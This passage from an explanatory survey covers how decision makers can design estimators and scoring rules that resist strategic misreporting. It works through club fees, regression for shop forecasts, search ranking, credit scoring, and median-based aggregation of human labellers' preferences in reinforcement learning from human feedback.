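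The method also assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how common good shopkeepers are and how reliable impressions tend to be. If Asha thinks Bina is too optimistic about everyone, she may want to lower Bina's forecast even when her own impression of Devi is good.

Quadratic payments also reliably encourage honest reports only if people care solely about the average payment. Someone who dislikes risk can make the payment more predictable by moving the report towards 50%. For example, a person who values money by its square root, has no other wealth and believes the probability is 30% does best by reporting about 35%. A decision maker can avoid this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, since the report then affects only the chance of winning. Dislike of risk probably matters little for payments of 25 rupees, but it matters much more in a decision market where an expert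 might win or owe thousands of dollars.

### How much to explain

Few people could work out from the payment formula that reporting their true beliefs would earn them more. The researchers in Amravati didn't show participants the formula and told them only that people who reported honestly would earn about 100 rupees more on average, two thirds of a day's wage.

Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth had already tried this approach with a similar group. As the online appendix describes, surveyors fully explained a simple payment for accuracy to some people, and told others only that honesty would maximise their earnings under a peer-based payment. Both groups were more accurate than people who received no payment for accuracy, with no meaningful difference between the two. In *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) also estimated what participants expected others to say. They found that honest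 answers did maximise participants' expected earnings, so the short instruction was true, at least when people had not agreed on their answers beforehand.

Hussam and colleagues cite work by David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson (2020) as evidence that people may report their beliefs more accurately when they don't see the details of a payment rule.

These results support using a short instruction rather than a full explanation, but they don't show that an instruction would work without money. In Amravati, the paid groups were all told to be honest, and no unpaid group was. Participants also had little time to learn how the payments worked. With repeated use, they might find that honesty pays, as the researchers expect, or that agreeing on the answers pays more.

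## Estimators and scores that give less reward for distortion

Paying people for accurate reports works only if the decision maker can compare the reports with a later outcome or with other people's answers. If neither is available, the decision maker can still choose how much each report affects the result.

Suppose three members of a club want a weekly fee of $2, $3 and $7. If the club charges the mean of their answers, honest answers give a fee of $4. The third member can report $16, which raises the mean to the $7 that member wants. If the club charges the median, the fee is $3, and a report of $16 doesn't change it because $3 is still the middle answer. The member who wants $2 can't gain either, since that member can only move the median by reporting more than $3, which raises the fee.

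When the fee is the mean of the members' answers, one member's exaggeration gives the others a reason to exaggerate too. If the club accepts answers between $0 and $10, all three members misreport in equilibrium. The first two report $0 and the third reports $10, which makes the fee $3.33.

### What the median requires

A rule is strategyproof if honest reporting is best for each person whatever the others report. This is stronger than incentive compatibility, because honesty must be best even when the others lie. In 1980 Hervé Moulin found all the strategyproof rules that choose one number and treat everyone alike. According to *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018), each such rule combines the reports of n people with n + 1 fixed values, called phantoms, and takes the median of them all.

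The three club members would need four phantoms. If two are extremely low and two extremely high, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If one is extremely low, two are at $5 and one is extremely high, the fee stays at $5 unless all three members want to move it in the same direction. Moulin's list does not include the mean, because no choice of phantoms produces it.

The theorem assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has one favourite value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Suppose the third member wants $7 because it would pay for a coach, but otherwise wants the fee to be as low as possible. This member prefers $2 to $3, and can get $2 by reporting $0.

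The median also fails if everyone wants more. If the club paid its members the agreed amount, the member who needs only $2 could report $16 and raise the median from $3 to $7. Applicants for a grant or a college place are usually in this position, so the median is of little use for deciding who gets treated. It suits choices where people disagree about the right level of something they share.

### From one number to a regression

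*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extends the idea to predictions that differ from person to person. One of its examples is the fashion company Zara, which forecasts each shop's demand from past sales and the manager's requests. The paper quotes a study by Caro and others, who believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when they suspected a shortage.

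In the simplest version of the model, the company knows each shop's characteristics x, but only the shop's manager knows a value y. The manager wants the forecast for that shop to be as close to y as possible. Ordinary regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Points further from the line have more influence on it, so a manager whose y lies above the line can raise the forecast toward y by reporting a number above y.

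Least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of the errors without squaring them, removes this reward. Suppose a manager above the line raises the reported value by 10. This adds 10 to the error of every line close to the fitted one, so the fitted line still has a smaller total error than those lines. Because the total error is a convex function of the line, the fitted line also has a smaller total error than every other line, and the forecast doesn't change. The manager can change it only by reporting a value below the line, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction. Dekel and colleagues prove that if a group of managers lie together and one of them gains, another must lose. The rule needs a fixed way to choose among lines that fit equally well.

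Other measures of error do worse. Dekel and colleagues show that any measure that grows faster than every straight line, as squared error does, gives someone a reason to lie in some data set that the regression can't fit perfectly. Measures that grow more slowly can also give people a reason to lie. If four people want 1, 2, 4 and 6, the single number that minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors is 2. If the fourth person reports 4 instead of 6, the result becomes 4, which is closer to what they want.

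These methods elicit the forecast each manager wants, which may differ from the demand the manager expects. If Zara allocates scarce stock in proportion to its forecasts, a manager who expects to sell 100 items may want a forecast of 150. Least absolute deviations gives that manager no reason to report 200, but it gives no reason to report 100 either.

### People who supply several data points

The guarantee also fails when one person controls several points. Suppose a company uses one forecast for six shops. One manager's shops have true values of 1, 1 and 0, and the other's have 0, 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0 and 1 fit equally well, and the company breaks the tie by choosing 0. If the first manager reports 1 for all three shops, the forecast becomes 1, which is right for two of that manager's shops instead of one.

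Dekel and colleagues propose project-and-fit, which replaces each person's values with the single number that fits them best, then takes the median of all the resulting values. A person gains nothing by making this replacement in advance, since the method does it anyway.

However, the method can return a value that is wrong for most of the data. Suppose just over half of the managers have a value of 1 at just over half of their shops, and every other value is 0. Project-and-fit returns 1, which is wrong for almost three quarters of the shops, while 0 would be wrong for only about a quarter. Its error is never more than three times the smallest possible, and no strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a lower ratio. Project-and-fit can be manipulated when it fits sloping lines that need not pass through zero.

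### The accuracy lost

For the club, the squared errors add up to 14 around the mean of $4 and 17 around the median of $3. When the result is a single number, the total squared error around the median is at most twice the smallest possible total, because the median always lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

Chen, Podimata and colleagues prove that for some sets of known characteristics, no strategyproof regression method can guarantee less than twice the squared error of ordinary regression. In their proof, many people report 0 and one person, whose characteristics are far from everyone else's, reports Y. Ordinary regression fits a compromise between the reports, which keeps the total squared error to Y²/2 but also rewards exaggeration. Under a strategyproof method, the prediction for a person must either equal that person's report or stay the same when the report changes slightly.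 If the prediction for the distant person ever rises with Y, it must equal Y for some report, and the squared errors for the others then add up to at least Y². If it never rises, the squared error for the distant person alone is at least Y².

In the worst case, least absolute deviations is guaranteed only to keep the squared error within n times the smallest possible, where n is the number of people. Chen, Podimata and colleagues leave open whether a better strategyproof method exists and how the methods compare on data with ordinary random errors.

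Least absolute deviations remains strategyproof if the analyst gives people different fixed weights or adds a convex penalty for complicated fits. The resistant line is also strategyproof. To fit it, the analyst divides people into a left and a right group by a known characteristic, then draws the line that has a median error of zero in each group. The method extends to any number of characteristics. However, quantile regression, which fits a percentile other than the median, can reward lying, even though percentiles of a single list of numbers do not.

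### Why a decision maker should underweight the data

When everyone wants a higher result, the decision maker can reduce distortion by giving less weight to data that people can distort. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik work out how much less in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by their text, which owners can change to rank higher.

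Let η be the value a site would show if its owner ignored the ranking, and γ the owner's skill at adjusting it. The search engine sees only the adjusted value x. It gives the site a ranking score

y = βx + β₀

and wants y to be as close as possible to η. The owner wants a high y, but moving x away from η costs (x − η)²/(2γ). One more unit of x brings the owner β and costs (x − η)/γ, so the owner's best response is

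x = η + βγ

Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The search engine can use the constant β₀ to remove the average effect of manipulation. The expected squared error that remains is

L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between sites. The second comes from differences in owners' skill. It rises with the fourth power of β because a larger weight encourages more manipulation and passes more of it through to the ranking. If all owners were equally skilled, the second term would vanish and the constant would correct everything, much as a higher cutoff does when everyone has the same manipulation buffer.

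Once owners have responded to β, an ordinary regression of η on x gives the weight that best predicts η from the new data:

b(β) = 1/(1 + β²)

| Weight in use | Best predictive weight for the resulting data | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 |

A search engine that estimated its weight on the text before anyone manipulated it would choose 1, and once manipulation began it would do no better than if it ignored the text. If it kept re-estimating, it would settle at 0.68, the weight that best fits the data produced when that weight is in use. But the error is lowest at 0.59, a smaller weight than the resulting data would justify.

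The total error is the sum of information loss, the error that would remain even with the best prediction from x, and misallocation, the extra error from not using that prediction. At a weight of 0.68, misallocation is zero. Lowering the weight by 0.01 adds only about 0.0004 of misallocation, because misallocation is flat around its minimum, but cuts information loss by about 0.006, so the total error falls. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that the best weight is below every positive weight at which re-estimation could settle, including when skill and quality are correlated.

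The robust formula that Björkegren and colleagues tested in Kenya follows similar reasoning. Its success against a formula that ignored manipulation supports allowing for manipulation when setting the weights. The experiment did not compare it with a formula that the designers had repeatedly re-estimated.

The result also depends on the decision maker's goal. A firm that tests job applicants may value the skill that lets some of them raise their scores. In the numerical example, if this skill makes up more than about 38% of the quantity the firm wants to predict, the best weight is higher than the one re-estimation settles on. A firm that wants applicants to work hard may also prefer a higher weight, while a government that counts the effort of gaming as a loss should set the weight even lower than the result implies. The proof covers only rules that are linear in x.

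### The temptation to use all the information

Once site owners have responded to a weight of 0.59, the search engine could cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258 by switching to 0.74. If owners then expected it to re-estimate every time, the error would eventually settle at 0.318. As with the coupon lottery, a decision maker who expects to face the same people for long should keep the original rule.

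A bank in a competitive market may not be able to resist using the data fully, because it would lose business to rivals that did. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies a remedy in which an intermediary sees the applicant's features and gives the bank only a score. The intermediary commits to the scoring formula, and the bank can respond to the score however it likes.

Suppose the bank predicts an applicant's quality, which has a variance of 1, from two features. The first is the share of their credit limit that applicants leave unused. It would reveal quality exactly if nobody manipulated it, but applicants can raise it by spreading their spending over several cards, and their ability to do so has a variance of 1. The second is the length of their credit history, which they cannot change. It measures quality with an unrelated error, also of variance 1. Solving Ball's model for this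 case gives the following results.

| Arrangement | Weight on unused credit | Weight on credit history | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank sees both features | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Bank sees only the score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Bank sees both but can commit to a formula | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The score achieves about 70% of the improvement that full commitment would bring. It puts less weight on unused credit to discourage manipulation, and more on credit history to compensate. The bank takes the score at face value because it is right on average. If the bank could see the underlying features, it would want weights of 0.65 and 0.18 instead, and applicants who expected this would manipulate more.

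The method needs at least two features, because with only one the bank could undo a reduced weight by multiplying the score. The method also fails if the bank can get the original data elsewhere. Ball shows that the intermediary can't do better by adding randomness to such a score.

### Keeping the rule secret

With Ball's score, the bank doesn't see the applicant's features, but the applicant knows exactly how the intermediary calculates the score. When the rule is secret instead, the decision maker sees all the features and the applicant has to guess which ones count.

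Secrecy can work for a while, as it did in the Kenyan experiment. In the search example, a secret weight of 1 would give perfect rankings if owners never learned it, and an error of 1 if they did. A public weight of 0.59 gives an error of 0.289 for certain, so the secret weight is better on average only if the chance of discovery is below 29%. Secrecy also favours applicants with inside knowledge, as in the earlier admissions example.

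A decision maker can also publish the odds of a random draw but hide its outcome. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, consider someone who judges a long sequence of applicants and picks a rule at random for each. They measure performance by regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. Citing a 2023 result by Ahmadi and others, they report that if applicants don't learn which rule was drawn before they respond, regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If applicants do learn it, regret can grow more slowly, and the extra mistakes per applicant shrink towards zero. Under the algorithm in the 2026 paper, quadrupling the number of applicants only about doubles the regret.

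This is a worst-case result, and a decision maker can sometimes do better by hiding the draw. The coupon lottery earned $5.70 per customer because customers had to decide whether to wait before they knew if they would get a coupon. If the shop instead announced each morning whether full carts would get one, and they did on 75% of days, it would earn $5.47, less than the $5.63 from a guaranteed coupon. When the same kinds of people keep arriving, a revealed draw can never beat the best fixed rule, because it only averages over fixed rules. A hidden draw sometimes can, but in other settings it can do much worse.

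### When dropping a variable makes people lie

People may have a reason to misreport even to a statistician who shares their goals exactly. *The Model Selection Curse* (2018), by Eliaz and Spiegler, studies a statistician who chooses an action for someone based on that person's report and on data about other people. The statistician also uses the data to decide which characteristics to take into account, a step called model selection.

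For example, suppose an app recommends monthly hours of exercise. The ideal is 11 hours for people with desk jobs and 10 for everyone else. The app estimates each group's ideal from a small sample. Each estimate independently has a 90% chance of being 1 hour too low and a 10% chance of being 9 hours too high, so it is right on average. If the two estimates differ by less than 5 hours, the app ignores the question about desk jobs and recommends the average of the two to everyone.

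A user's answer then matters only when exactly one of the estimates is far too high. The table shows what happens to a user with a desk job in these equally likely cases.

| Which estimate is too high | Honest user gets | Squared error | Lying user gets | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk jobs | 20 hours | 81 | 9 hours | 4 |
| Everyone else | 10 hours | 1 | 19 hours | 64 |

The average squared error is 41 for an honest user and 34 for a lying one, so a user with a desk job does better by denying it. If the app always used the answer, honesty would be better, because the average squared error would be 9 for an honest user and 10 for a lying one. Selection creates the problem because it leads the app to use the answer only in unusual samples.

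A user would have to know a lot about the app's errors to notice this incentive, which may fade as the sample grows. With accurate estimates of 10 and 11, the app in the example would never use the answer, so lying would be pointless. If the app also lowered its 5-hour threshold far enough as the data improved, it would always use the answer, and the user would do better to answer honestly.

In *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, Caner and Eliaz study large samples using LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks estimated effects and sets small ones to zero. They point out that Eliaz and Spiegler's examples involve yes-or-no characteristics, a fixed number of observations and a fixed penalty for including a variable. These examples show that people may misreport, but not which conditions would keep them honest when the sample is large and the penalty adjusts to the sample.

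### Feedback used to train AI systems

Developers often train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people known as labellers say which of two outputs they prefer. A labeller can misstate these preferences to influence how the system behaves. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two existing methods for combining labellers' preferences can be manipulated in this way. Under one of them, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case reduce average welfare almost to zero.

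They also prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labellers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed outputs. Suppose one labeller values output A at 1 and B at 0.99, while nine others value A at 0 and B at 1. A method that follows the first labeller picks A, which has an average value of 0.1, compared with 0.999 for B.

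To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that a labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity and formality, and that the system can vary each feature independently of the others. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
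3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

If three labellers give brevity weights of 1, 1 and −1, both the mean and the median favour short answers. The third labeller could make the mean negative by claiming −5, but the median would still be 1. The median therefore also ignores the strength of the preference when a labeller truly feels that strongly. Independence between features matters because, if shorter answers had to be less detailed, a labeller could exaggerate one weight to influence the other.

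Since the method has to estimate the weights, it is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most a labeller can gain by lying is of the order of

κ · √(d/n)

where κ is larger when the comparisons reveal less about the behaviours the system might choose. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. If labellers are honest, the loss of average welfare is at most of the order of

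√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where κ* is a similar measure for the best behaviour alone. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second, so ten times as many labellers would each have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. The first term shrinks because the median is assumed to approach the mean in a large group. If two thirds of all labellers had a weight of 1 and the rest −5, the median would favour the wrong behaviour however many of them took part.

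### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it requires | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Median of reports | Single-peaked preferences over a shared result | Strength of feeling, and up to half of the attainable precision in squared error |
| Least absolute deviations or a resistant line | Each person controls one point and wants the prediction close to it | The compromises that make ordinary regression accurate |
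| Project-and-fit | One common prediction for everyone, judged by absolute error | Up to three times the smallest possible error |
| Less weight on manipulable data | An estimate of how much gaming ability varies, and the power to keep to the chosen weight | Information that would improve decisions once people have responded |
| Coarse score | Several features, a committed intermediary and a decision maker who can't see the features | Detail about each applicant |
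| Secret rule | Applicants who can't work out the rule | Equal access to information, and accuracy if the rule leaks |
| Variable selection that settles as data grow | A sample large enough that chance rarely decides which variables count | Quick use of variables whose effects are still uncertain |
| Median of labellers' weights | Features that vary independently, and many comparisons per labeller | Strength of feeling and an exact guarantee of honesty |
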